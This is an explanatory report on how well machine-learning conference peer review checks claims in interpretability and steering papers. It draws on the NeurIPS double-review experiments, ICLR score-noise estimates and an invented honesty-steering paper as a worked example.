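# How conference peer review filters claims in interpretability and steering research

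## How interpretability and steering papers are reviewed

Interpretability research tries to explain how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Developers design the training process for a large language model, but the steps the model uses to answer a question emerge from training, and nobody writes them down. Mechanistic interpretability looks for those steps in the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Where a person might carry digits, the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

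In steering, researchers try to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, usually without retraining it. A common tool is the steering vector, a fixed direction that they add to the activations to push behaviour one way, for instance away from lying.

People concerned with AI safety have a particular reason to want both, because testing a model from the outside covers only the situations that testers thought of. Sharkey and colleagues name goals that go further: monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying its internal mechanisms, and predicting what it will do in untested situations. A developer or an official who relies on such a result needs it to be true but will rarely rerun the experiments. They can, however, easily find out whether the paper passed peer review.

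Much of this research goes through peer review at one of three annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In explaining their rules for 2027, the ICLR chairs say that one purpose of review is to communicate credibility to non-experts who must make decisions based on research. They also say that reviewers' judgments of significance are a matter of taste, while correctness is mostly objective but "can require a huge amount of work to verify".

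### Three kinds of claim in one paper

Take an invented paper, "An Honesty Direction in Language Models". Its authors start with an openly available chat model and 200 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for a truthful answer and its partner asks for a lie. The authors record the activations at one layer of the network, average them separately over the truthful and the lying prompts, and subtract:

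*v* = (average activation, truthful prompts) − (average activation, lying prompts)

When the model answers new questions, the researchers replace each activation *h* at the chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. On 500 factual questions, the share of false answers falls from 40% to 22%.

The abstract contains three claims. The behavioural claim is that adding the vector reduced false answers. The mechanism claim is that it did so by strengthening the model's internal representation of honesty. The generality claim is that the method makes language models more honest, which includes models and questions the authors never tried.

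A reader with a few hours can check much of the behavioural claim. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so chance does not explain a drop of 18 points. The reader can look up how the authors graded an answer as false, and whether they chose the layer and steering strength using different questions from the ones they report results on. To find out whether the code does what the paper describes, the reader would have to run it.

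The mechanism claim is harder, because other mechanisms could produce the same drop. Suppose the authors' logs contain the full counts below, but the paper prints only the top row.

| Answer | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| False | 40% | 22% |
| Declined to answer | 5% | 20% |
| Correct | 55% | 58% |

False answers fell by 18 points, while refusals rose by 15 and correct answers by 3, about one standard error. A vector that makes the model cautious would explain these numbers at least as well as one that makes it honest. A careful reader can think of this explanation without running experiments, and can ask for the missing rows. Deciding between the two explanations requires experiments, such as adding a random vector of the same length, building a second vector from cautious and confident prompts and comparing the effects, or removing the supposed honesty direction to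 see whether the model lies more. Sharkey and colleagues treat this kind of test as a separate step, validation, which comes after researchers have split a network into components and described what each one does, because the description is still a hypothesis until it is tested.

In 2026, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Anthropic researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state its guiding principles in reflections appended to conversations. Its dishonesty score on a test of fabrication fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training had not targeted that behaviour. When the researchers removed the vectors that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22. This rise is evidence that the vectors contributed to the original drop, which the drop alone did not show, because removing vectors that played no part should have changed little. A sceptic would still want to know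 that removing other vectors of similar size leaves the score unchanged.

A reader can gauge how general a result is by counting the models and question sets tested, and the invented paper has one of each. Testing another model takes new work, because each model has its own activations and therefore needs its own vector, layer and strength.

The unproven claims matter more for some uses than for others. A company that only wants fewer false answers from this one model may need only the behavioural result. If it wants to use the same direction as a lie detector, it needs the mechanism claim to be true, and if it wants to use the method on its next model, it also needs the method to generalise.

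### From submission to decision

The authors send the paper to NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2026) allows up to nine pages of main text, followed by technical appendices, with code in a separate file. Organisers can desk-reject a paper, which means rejecting it without full review, for breaking the rules on format or anonymity. Desk rejection can also catch some signs of carelessness. ICLR (2026), for example, desk-rejected papers that cited publications that do not exist. None of these checks examines the honesty vector.

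The conference then assigns submissions to reviewers. Reviewers see the submissions on OpenReview, a website many conferences use for reviewing, and bid for the ones they would like to read. A matching system combines the bids with other information about reviewers' expertise. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs write that they had come to rely less on bids because some people had used them to collude, and that this probably made the matching noisier in other ways. They add that even experienced reviewers may struggle with new topics. The honesty paper might go to a specialist in steering vectors, or to someone who knows language models well but has never had to tell an honesty direction from a caution direction.

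Reviewers then have a few weeks, or about three at ICLR in 2026, according to its reviewer guide. ICLR's totals work out to slightly more than four reviews per reviewer. Reviewers are volunteers with other jobs, so they have hours for each paper rather than days. ICML asks its reviewers to check "whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments", and warns that such checks often take up most of the reviewing time. All three conferences allow reviewers to skip the supplementary material, so if the authors explain in an appendix how they chose α, a reviewer can follow every rule and never see it.

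At NeurIPS, each reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives the paper an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence out of 5, where a 3 means they are "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. ICML uses the same wording for confidence and has a separate rating for soundness, reminding reviewers that a modest paper can be sound and that an exciting one must meet the same standard. Because soundness is rated with a single number, a reviewer who believes a paper's behavioural claim but doubts its mechanism has to combine both judgements in that number and explain the difference in the text.

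Suppose the honesty paper receives scores of 5, 4, 4 and 2. The reviewer who gave the 2 asks how often the steered model declined to answer. An area chair, the senior reviewer who handles the paper, reads the reviews and writes a first summary telling the authors what could change the outcome. The authors reply in a rebuttal, which NeurIPS limits to 10,000 characters per review. They may report new results but may not upload files or revise the paper. Here, they post the missing rows of the table and a quick test in which a random vector had no effect.

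Authors can therefore answer some objections in a rebuttal far better than others. Running a control with a random vector takes perhaps a day, but testing several other model families may not fit into the discussion period. ICLR also tells reviewers to request only extra experiments that are limited in scope and would not change the submission much. It is otherwise more generous to authors at this stage. ICLR says that in its 2027 process, authors may upload a revised paper during about two weeks of public discussion. Software marks the changes, but reviewers may ignore revisions that depart too far from the original.

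The sceptical reviewer is satisfied that the authors answered the question and raises the score from 2 to 4. A raised score is weaker evidence of a reviewer's support than it looks. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the back-and-forth with authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair.

The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection and discusses the decision with a senior area chair, while the program chairs settle difficult cases. Scores guide the decision but don't determine it. At NeurIPS in 2025, area chairs sometimes won acceptance for papers that reviewers disliked, and sometimes had highly rated papers rejected after finding serious problems the reviewers had missed. Authors could not answer these late objections because another round would have taken weeks. This extra reading helps,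 but with 1,663 area chairs for 21,575 submissions, or about 13 papers each, it is limited. The conference accepted 24.52% of submissions.

The honesty paper is accepted. Its authors promise to add the refusal counts to the appendix, and they leave the title unchanged. The reviewers had good evidence that steering reduced false answers in one model. Nobody tested whether the vector represents honesty or tried a second model, but the acceptance applies to every claim in the abstract.

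### Reliability and validity

The reliability of peer review is how much independent reviewers or committees agree about the same paper. This is different from its validity, which is how accurately their verdicts reflect whether the paper's claims are true.

Two committees can agree on every paper and still be wrong about most of them. For example, they might separately review ten steering papers, five with true central claims and five with false ones, and both accept the same five, the ones with the clearest writing and the largest effects. If two of the accepted papers have true claims and three have false ones, each committee has also rejected three papers with true claims, so only four of its ten decisions are right. Coin tosses would get five right on average. This can happen without negligence because all the reviewers read the same nine pages, and if a paper omits its refusal counts,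 no reviewer sees them.

In the blog post *Writing That is Language Now?*, sfeucht (2025) describes a nonsensical ICLR submission, written by a language model, that two reviewers each scored 8 out of 10. A third reviewer flagged it, and the organisers later desk-rejected it. Two reviewers can therefore agree on a high score for a bad paper, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

Disagreement between two committees is firmer evidence about their accuracy than agreement is. If they judge only whether a claim is true, one of them is wrong each time they differ. If they differ on 20 papers out of 100, they have made at least 20 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 10%. Agreement doesn't guarantee that either committee is right. Real conference committees also judge significance, on which competent reviewers may reasonably differ, so some of their disagreements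 are not errors.

### How results reach readers

Many results in this field reach readers before conference peer review, and some are never submitted to a conference. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which carries both long research articles and informal notes. One note in the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* is about predicting which of a model's internal features will steer its behaviour. In the introduction to the June 2026 edition, Anthropic asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". This warning is fair, but people who cite the results can easily leave it out.

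Research published on a company's site can still get serious scrutiny. The Anthropic research on Claude Haiku 4.5 came with outside commentary, which *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports included an independent replication of the core claims on another developer's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. That replication is better evidence that the claims generalize than a reviewer's score could be. In other cases the checking comes later. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the rival interpretability company Goodfire, tests a method for tracing a model's computations that Anthropic published in 2025, using a case where the mechanism was already known. These checks are irregular because somebody has to find a result interesting enough to spend weeks on it, and the developer decides whether to publish what the critics think.

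On forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, readers comment on work after it is published. The same is true of preprints, which are papers that authors post on public servers such as arXiv without peer review. All three conferences let authors post a preprint while reviewers are still reading the anonymous submission, so a steering result can gather citations for months before a decision and keep them after a rejection. Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to conferences, review papers in advance, but usually to a lower standard. The field's main workshop, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, now also has to deal with AI-written submissions. If a workshop publishes no proceedings, authors can submit the same work to a main conference afterwards.

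*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, judges papers on narrower criteria than the conferences do. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor, whose job is much like an area chair's, assigns at least three reviewers. They answer yes or no to whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* do not require novelty, and they allow authors to reduce claims that go beyond the evidence instead of running more experiments. This option would suit the honesty paper well. Its authors could retitle it "A Vector That Reduces False Answers in One Chat Model" and drop its other claims. A conference reviewer may ask for the same change, but conference papers also compete on significance, and the narrower title makes a weaker case.

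### Which review records are public

Measuring how well peer review filters claims in interpretability and steering papers requires the reviews, including those of rejected papers, but venues differ a good deal in what they release.

| Venue | Reviews of accepted papers | Reviews of rejected papers | Can authors revise the paper during review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Public | Public | Yes |
| NeurIPS | Public | Public only if the authors opt in | No |
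| ICML | Public since 2025 | Public only if the authors opt in | No |
| TMLR | Public | Public | Yes |

ICLR discloses the most. It keeps rejected submissions online, along with those that authors withdrew before a decision, often after seeing low scores. It warns newcomers that their names will stay attached to all of these submissions. TMLR also keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public once reviewing has begun, but lets their authors stay anonymous. ICML introduced public reviews in 2025, so outsiders cannot read what reviewers asked about the interpretability papers it accepted before then. Since 2026, it has also published the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version, so readers can see whether review led authors to narrow a claim.

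Even the ICLR record is flawed for its latest complete year. During the discussion period for the 2026 conference, somebody exploited a weakness in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Threats and attempts at collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the rebuttals and brought in new area chairs, so the official scores for that year do not show which reviewers the authors had persuaded.

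Rejections at NeurIPS and ICML are public only if authors choose to publish them. Authors who do so are unlikely to be typical, and may well be the ones who think the reviewers were wrong. A study of accepted papers at these conferences can find false claims that reviewers let through, but estimating how many sound papers they rejected requires data from ICLR or from organisers willing to open their private records.

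## Experiments in which two committees judged the same papers

Conference organisers can measure the reliability of peer review by giving the same papers to two committees that work separately. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021 with random samples of its submissions. Both times, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

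### The 2014 experiment

NeurIPS, then abbreviated NIPS, received 1,678 submissions in 2014. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of them at random for double review. They randomly split the 1,474 reviewers into two halves and allocated the 92 area chairs so that both halves had experts across the conference's subjects. Each half then took the 170 papers through reviews, rebuttal, discussion and a decision.

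Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates. Area chairs did, and as Lawrence admits in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (2015), they may have treated those papers slightly better despite instructions not to. Before reviewing began, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. Four papers dropped out along the way. The decisions on the other 166 were:

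| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 22 + 21 = 43 papers, or 25.9%, so Cortes was almost exactly right.

Somebody reading an accepted paper wants to know the chance that another committee would have rejected it. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. Together, the other committee disagreed with 43 of 87 acceptances, or 49%. The same 43 disagreements are only 26% of the 166 submissions, because each committee rejected about three papers in four and most of their agreement was about rejections.

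Some accounts, including François's *Arbitrariness of Peer Review* (2015), give a figure nearer 60%. Lawrence attributes the difference to early commentators using the acceptance rate of the whole conference, about 23%. The two committees accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers, and the figure from the table is 49%.

### Comparing the committees with chance

Two committees that accepted papers at random would also agree often, since both would reject most papers. Lawrence's *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* compares the real results with those expected if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. The random committees would both accept about 10 papers, both reject about 93, and disagree on the remaining 62, or 37.5%. Each would reject three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The real committees agreed on twice as many acceptances and disagreed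 on 43 papers.

Cohen's kappa puts this comparison on a single scale, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means complete agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the committees agreed. The other term, *p*ₑ, is the share on which they would have agreed if each had accepted the same number of papers as it really did, but at random. For 2014:

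*p*ₒ = (22 + 101) / 166 = 0.741

*p*ₑ = (43/166 × 44/166) + (123/166 × 122/166) = 0.613

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, a third fewer than the about 64 disagreements that chance would have produced.

Kappa does not show whether the committees agreed mainly about the weak papers. Suppose both had rejected the same 80 weak papers, and each had then tossed a fair coin for each of the other 86. On average, they would both have accepted 21.5 papers, both rejected 101.5 and split on 43, which almost exactly matches the real table. Nobody thinks the committees worked this way, and other models also fit, such as one in which a paper's chances rise gradually with its quality. But the table alone is not evidence that reviewers could rank the better half of the submissions.

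With only 166 papers, the estimates are also imprecise. Lawrence calculates that a new committee would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. Even the low end is well above the 25% that would be kept if papers were accepted at random.

### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and its program chairs wanted to know whether decisions had become less consistent. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe choosing a tenth of the papers at random and assigning each one twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs. They then copied each of these papers in OpenReview and split its reviewers and area chairs at random between the two versions, making sure that no senior area chair handled both. This time nobody told the committees about the experiment. The authors knew because they received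 two sets of reviews, and the program chairs asked them to answer each set independently.

When the first reviews went out, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration. One committee accepted 206 of them and the other 195, with 99 in common.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Papers both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
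| Joint acceptances to expect by chance | 11 | 46 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The chairs found no evidence that growth had made the process more or less noisy. The results are close, and the drop in disagreement from 26% to 23% probably doesn't reflect a real change. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews, and the chairs counted each of these as an agreement. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that a withdrawn paper cannot add a disagreement, because no committee decided it. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 out of 764, or 26.6%, and kappa falls to 0.31. The 23% figure may still be a fair description of the whole pool, since authors were most likely to withdraw when both copies were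 heading for rejection.

Authors also behaved differently because they knew about the experiment. A duplicated paper got in if either committee accepted it and nobody had found a fatal flaw, so its authors had two chances. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed rebuttal only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. The committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Neglecting the lower-scoring copy probably made the committees disagree more often than they would have in ordinary reviewing. Nobody can say by how much, but counting withdrawals as agreement has the opposite effect.

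### Spotlights and selectivity

NeurIPS selects some accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". In 2021 one committee recommended 25 papers as spotlights and the second recommended 23. Each committee rejected 13 of the other's choices outright, a combined rejection rate of 54%, compared with 51% for accepted papers in general. There were too few spotlights to show that they did worse than ordinary acceptances, but they plainly didn't do much better, even though readers naturally take them as the safest results.

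The chairs then considered a stricter conference that accepted only the papers recommended for talks or spotlights. The two committees would have accepted 29 and 25 papers, with three in common. They would have disagreed on 48 papers, only 8% fewer than the 52 or so expected from random choice. (The chairs' first post gives 3%, which does not match its own counts.) At the real threshold, the reduction in disagreements was 35%. Excluding only the papers that area chairs had marked as weak acceptances lowered it to 25%, while adding the best of the rejected papers left it at 35%.

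Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, meaning that rerunning its review would replace a larger share of the accepted papers. Accepting more papers might not make a conference much less arbitrary.

Part of this is arithmetic, as Lawrence pointed out after the 2014 experiment. If two committees disagree on 10 papers out of 100, with each accepting five that the other rejects, those five make up a tenth of each list when the committees accept 50 papers each, and half when they accept 10 each. The rest of the effect comes from the reviewers, who in 2021 agreed less about which papers were outstanding than about which were good enough.

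The chairs' calculation assumes that reviewers at a stricter conference would behave as they did at this one. In 2021 the committees spent most of their effort deciding whether to accept papers, and choosing spotlights mattered less. If only 3% of papers could get in, reviewers might examine the leading candidates more closely. Even so, the data don't support treating a spotlight as a stronger guarantee than acceptance.

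### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 decisions, the chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. Respondents commented on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

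The area chairs' original recommendations also suggest that much of the disagreement concerned borderline papers. Many area chairs had marked a decision as one that could go the other way. Excluding splits in which one committee had noted that its decision could go the way the other's did lowers the disagreement from 23% to 16%, so not every split should be treated as a mistake. The survey may overstate how comfortable people were with their verdicts, though, because those who answered were probably the more diligent ones.

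In some cases, one committee also found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work with much the same result. These cases are the important ones for anyone relying on a paper's claims. The chairs do not say how many there were, but they report rejecting four papers for flaws they considered fatal, even though one committee had accepted them. In two further cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the papers were accepted on conditions that both committees set.

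In an ordinary year, each of those four papers would have gone to a single committee and could well have appeared at the conference. Four is also a minimum, because the experiment counts a paper as an agreed acceptance when both committees miss its flaw. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* that even reviewers of the same paper mostly raised different points, so both committees could easily miss the same flaw.

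Discussion among reviewers had little visible effect on consistency at NeurIPS in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If each discussion had brought its committee closer to some fact about the paper, the two committees' scores should also have moved closer to each other.

A similar experiment at a smaller conference found more agreement. In 2018 Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at Freiburg, ran it on one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA). *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that two committees of 12 people each reviewed the same 51 submissions. Bast measured how similarly the committees ranked the papers that had at least some chance of acceptance, from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical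 ones. Similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after reviewers discussed each paper, then fell to 0.58 when the committees compared the remaining papers with one another.

Bast took unusual care to keep those discussions going, reminding people whenever a thread stalled. NeurIPS is also far larger than ESA, and its reviewers share less background. Discussion may therefore be able to make verdicts more consistent, but not do so at the conferences where most interpretability papers go. The ESA result is only suggestive, because it comes from 51 papers in another field.

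### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence returned to the 2014 data seven years later to ask what the reviewers' scores had measured. They used a simple model in which the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* is a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

*f*ᵢ is the paper's quality as its reviewers jointly see it, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer generally is, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains, including that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Lawrence gives the fitted variances as 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for the remainder. After a correction for generosity, quality accounts for 1.28 of the remaining variance of 2.55, hence the claim that review scores are half objective and half subjective.

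Even the estimate of a half may be too high. An average of several reviews should be more stable than a single review, so the correlation of 0.586 between the committees' averages in 2021 implies a much weaker one between individual reviewers. Huang estimates it at about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers and 0.32 if it had three. One possible reason these figures fall below a half is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and adjust their scores, and a model like this one attributes the resulting agreement to quality.

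Calling the part that reviewers share "objective" is also misleading. If three reviewers of the invented honesty paper were all impressed by the fall in false answers and none asked about refusals, their shared mistake would go into *f*ᵢ and count as quality.

Cortes and Lawrence therefore used citations as an outside measure. Among the accepted papers, they found no correlation between the 2014 quality scores and later citation counts. They also traced where the rejected papers had eventually appeared, and found that higher scores correlated with more citations among those papers. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

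The contrast is suggestive, but any correlation was harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores covered a narrower range. Accepted papers had all met the same standard, while rejected papers ranged from hopeless to nearly good enough.

Citations are a poor measure of correctness because researchers also use and discuss papers that are wrong. Hundreds of authors might cite the honesty paper because its vector is easy to compute, because they need a baseline, or because they dispute what the vector represents. A careful paper showing that the vector works by making the model more cautious might get a tenth as many citations. Citation counts also depend on timing, topic and the authors' fame.

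Reviewers may therefore have separated true claims from false ones quite well among the accepted papers, even though they failed to predict which papers would be widely cited. The correlation among rejected papers isn't evidence that reviewers spotted false claims, because readers can find a paper dull for the same reasons that reviewers did. Finding out how well reviewers separate true claims from false ones would require comparing their scores with the results of later attempts to test each paper's claims.

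### The case for the process

The two NeurIPS experiments are good evidence that reviewers respond to something in the papers rather than deciding at random, even when each has only a few hours. In both experiments, the committees agreed on about twice as many acceptances as chance would produce. In 2021, a paper accepted by one committee had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper the first committee had rejected.

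In the ESA experiment, the two committees agreed most about weak papers. Bast counted a paper as a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it the lowest score and no reviewer gave it a positive one. One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and neither committee considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. They agreed much less about the strongest papers. Nine papers were clear accepts for at least one committee, but only two of these were clear accepts for both, and four were rejected by the other committee.

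Bast thinks these results are probably close to the best a computer science conference can do, given the small community and the carefully matched committees. NeurIPS is probably noisier. The overall pattern is still what one would want from a coarse filter, and it fits the 2014 table, which a conference could produce by recognising the weak half of its submissions and guessing about the rest. A paper accepted at NeurIPS probably isn't among the weakest submissions, but the experiments give much less reason to prefer it to one that was narrowly rejected.

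How well rejecting weak papers protects readers from false claims depends on why those papers look weak. If reviewers give low scores for missing controls or a muddled method, rejecting low-scoring papers also removes many unsound ones. But bad English and unfashionable topics can also lower scores, and penalizing those doesn't filter out a false claim in a well-written paper on a popular topic. The people who ran these experiments recorded decisions and scores, which are not enough to determine why papers scored poorly.

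Lawrence's slides end with the remark that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. This is right for someone with a good paper, because the next committee may accept what the last one wrongly rejected. But bad papers also get another chance with each new committee. If a paper has a 15% chance each time, three further submissions give it a 39% chance of being accepted somewhere. Acceptance chances vary between papers, and one that has been rejected several times probably has worse odds than that. Still, rejection keeps a false claim out of a conference's own programme more reliably than it keeps the claim out of the literature.

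### Reliability without validity

If the 2021 committees had judged only whether each paper's claims were true, their disagreement on 23% of papers would imply an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The experiment sets no upper limit, because both committees could have been wrong about the same paper. Nobody has published a check of the claims in the 99 papers that both accepted, so it is unknown whether nearly all are sound or many have flaws that are hard to see in nine pages.

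*APRES* (2026), a paper about AI agents that revise and evaluate scientific papers, compares the consistency of AI reviewers with the human disagreement rates of 23% and 25.9%. The AI reviewers disagreed less often, which the paper presents as a step towards fair and effective review. In some of the comparisons, however, the two "committees" were the same model run twice. A model that always overlooks missing controls would make the same mistake in both runs, so a low disagreement rate doesn't show that its reviews are sound.

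Neither NeurIPS experiment has a separate result for interpretability, and both took place before most research on steering large language models. The 2021 sample was too small to produce a useful result for interpretability alone. If 3% of the sample were interpretability papers, for instance, there would be about 26 of them, and a disagreement rate of 23% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

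Committees may disagree either more or less about interpretability and steering papers than about papers in general. The methods are new and many reviewers have never used them, so acceptance may depend heavily on whether a paper reaches a specialist. But specialists in a young field often learned from the same few papers and may share the same blind spots, so two committees of them could agree unusually often about a steering paper and both be wrong. The general figures are a sensible but very uncertain starting guess for how consistently committees judge interpretability papers, and they don't measure how often reviewers are right.

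### Whether anyone has repeated the experiment

No major machine-learning conference appears to have run a two-committee experiment since 2021. In October 2026 Huang still listed the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements. A month later Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, urged ICLR to run one. The NeurIPS chairs' account of their 2025 process describes their efforts to keep decisions consistent but mentions no second committee. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the noise from ICLR's public scores.

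The 2021 result is the latest available, and reviewing has changed a good deal since. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and more than twice as many in 2025, and the chairs had to recruit many first-time area chairs. The finding that growth had not made decisions noisier covers only the years up to 2021.

Huang warns that conferences cannot repeat such experiments casually, because they have to review hundreds of papers twice. Bast dismisses this objection and considers the extra work negligible if one conference does it from time to time. The size of NeurIPS supports Bast's view, since reviewing another 882 papers twice would have added about 4% to its load in 2025. An experiment on interpretability alone would take even less work and, if the conference received 300 papers on the subject, could estimate the rate of disagreement to within about 5 percentage points.

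## Scores, decisions and withdrawals in ICLR's public record

ICLR publishes three or four scores for nearly every paper, including the ones it rejects, though it has no second committee to compare with its first. The scores carry information about the papers if reviewers of the same paper give similar scores and different papers receive different scores. They carry little if the scores for a single paper vary almost as much as scores in general. Arbuzov and colleagues used this comparison to estimate how much ICLR's decisions depend on which reviewers each paper gets.

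### Estimating noise from one set of reviews

Their model treats a reviewer's impression of a paper, *x*, as the paper's quality plus an error:

*x* = *s* + *e*

Quality, *s*, follows a normal distribution across papers, with a variance of 1. Each review has its own error, *e*, which is also normal and has a variance of *v*. The researchers call *v* the review noise. If *v* is 4, reviewers' errors vary four times as much as the papers do. Two reviews of the same paper share its quality but not their errors, so the correlation between them is:

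1 / (1 + *v*)

The researchers estimate that *v*, the variance of the error, is 4.21 for the first scores at ICLR 2027. Two reviews of the same paper therefore correlate at 1/5.21, or 0.19, where 0 means the reviews are unrelated and 1 means they are the same. Averaging three reviews divides *v* by three, to 1.40, so the average scores from two separate panels of three reviewers would correlate at 1/2.40, or 0.42.

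A paper one standard deviation above the mean is better than 84% of submissions. With this much noise, a single review has a 31% chance of placing it below the average submission, and the average of three reviews still has a 20% chance of doing so.

A simpler calculation with the 2023 ratings shows where such estimates come from. The ratings of a single paper had a variance of 2.27. Papers' average ratings also varied, but a variance of roughly 0.6 would appear even if every paper were equally good, because each average comes from only about four reviews. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.73 between papers. The correlation between two ratings of the same paper is therefore 0.73 / (0.73 + 2.27), or 0.24. The full model gives 0.27 because it accounts for reviewers having to round their impressions to one of six permitted ratings.

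The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so the researchers used first-round scores, which discussion and rebuttals had had little chance to change. Even then, as in Cortes and Lawrence's model, "quality" means whatever a paper's reviewers have in common, including their shared mistakes.

### The accepted list from 2023 to 2027

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference of 40,458 papers, the number with public ratings at ICLR 2027, to see how this noise affects decisions. They gave each paper a quality and a set of noisy ratings, then accepted the 32% with the highest average ratings, about the share that ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025. Because they knew every simulated paper's quality, they could count mistakes, which nobody could do at a real conference. They repeated the simulation for each year since 2023, using that year's noise, rating scale and number of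 reviews per paper.

| ICLR | Correlation between two reviews | Papers reviewed | Top-tenth papers rejected | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Accepted papers a rerun would accept again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.27 | 4,833 | 13% | 67.5% | 56.4% |
| 2024 | 0.23 | 6,954 | 15% | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| 2025 | 0.22 | 11,423 | 16% | 64.8% | 53.6% |
| 2026 | 0.20 | 18,791 | 17% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
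| 2027 | 0.19 | 40,458 | 25% | 58.5% | 47.0% |

The last three columns are simulated. Nobody has identified the real top tenth of ICLR papers or found that the conference rejected a quarter of them. Decisions in the simulation also depend only on first-round average scores, whereas ICLR's area chairs decide after the rebuttals.

Even in 2027, the simulated conference selects papers better than chance. If it accepted papers at random, 32% of those accepted would deserve their place. The median accepted paper is at the 75th percentile for quality, but 22% of accepted papers come from the bottom half of submissions.

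The results worsened slowly from 2023 to 2026, then dropped suddenly in 2027. Most of that drop came from two changes: ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one, and papers in the 2027 data had an average of 3.1 reviews instead of 3.9. Greater disagreement among reviewers had a smaller effect. When the researchers raised only this noise in their simulated 2026 conference to its 2027 level, the share of top-tenth papers rejected rose from about 17% to 18.5%. The coarser scale and fewer reviews per paper account for the rest of the rise to 25%.

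Three ratings on a four-level scale can produce only ten averages, so ties are common. In the simulation, 21% of papers average exactly 2.33, the acceptance cutoff, and the simulated conference chooses among them at random. A real area chair can read the tied papers and their reviews, so ICLR may well do better than the simulated 25%. ICLR may also accept a smaller share of submissions, as it did in 2026, and at a 28% acceptance rate the simulated conference rejects 30% of the top tenth. The researchers collected the 2027 ratings on 6 November 2026, before ICLR had made its decisions, and some reviews may still have been missing.

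### Growth and the shortage of high scores

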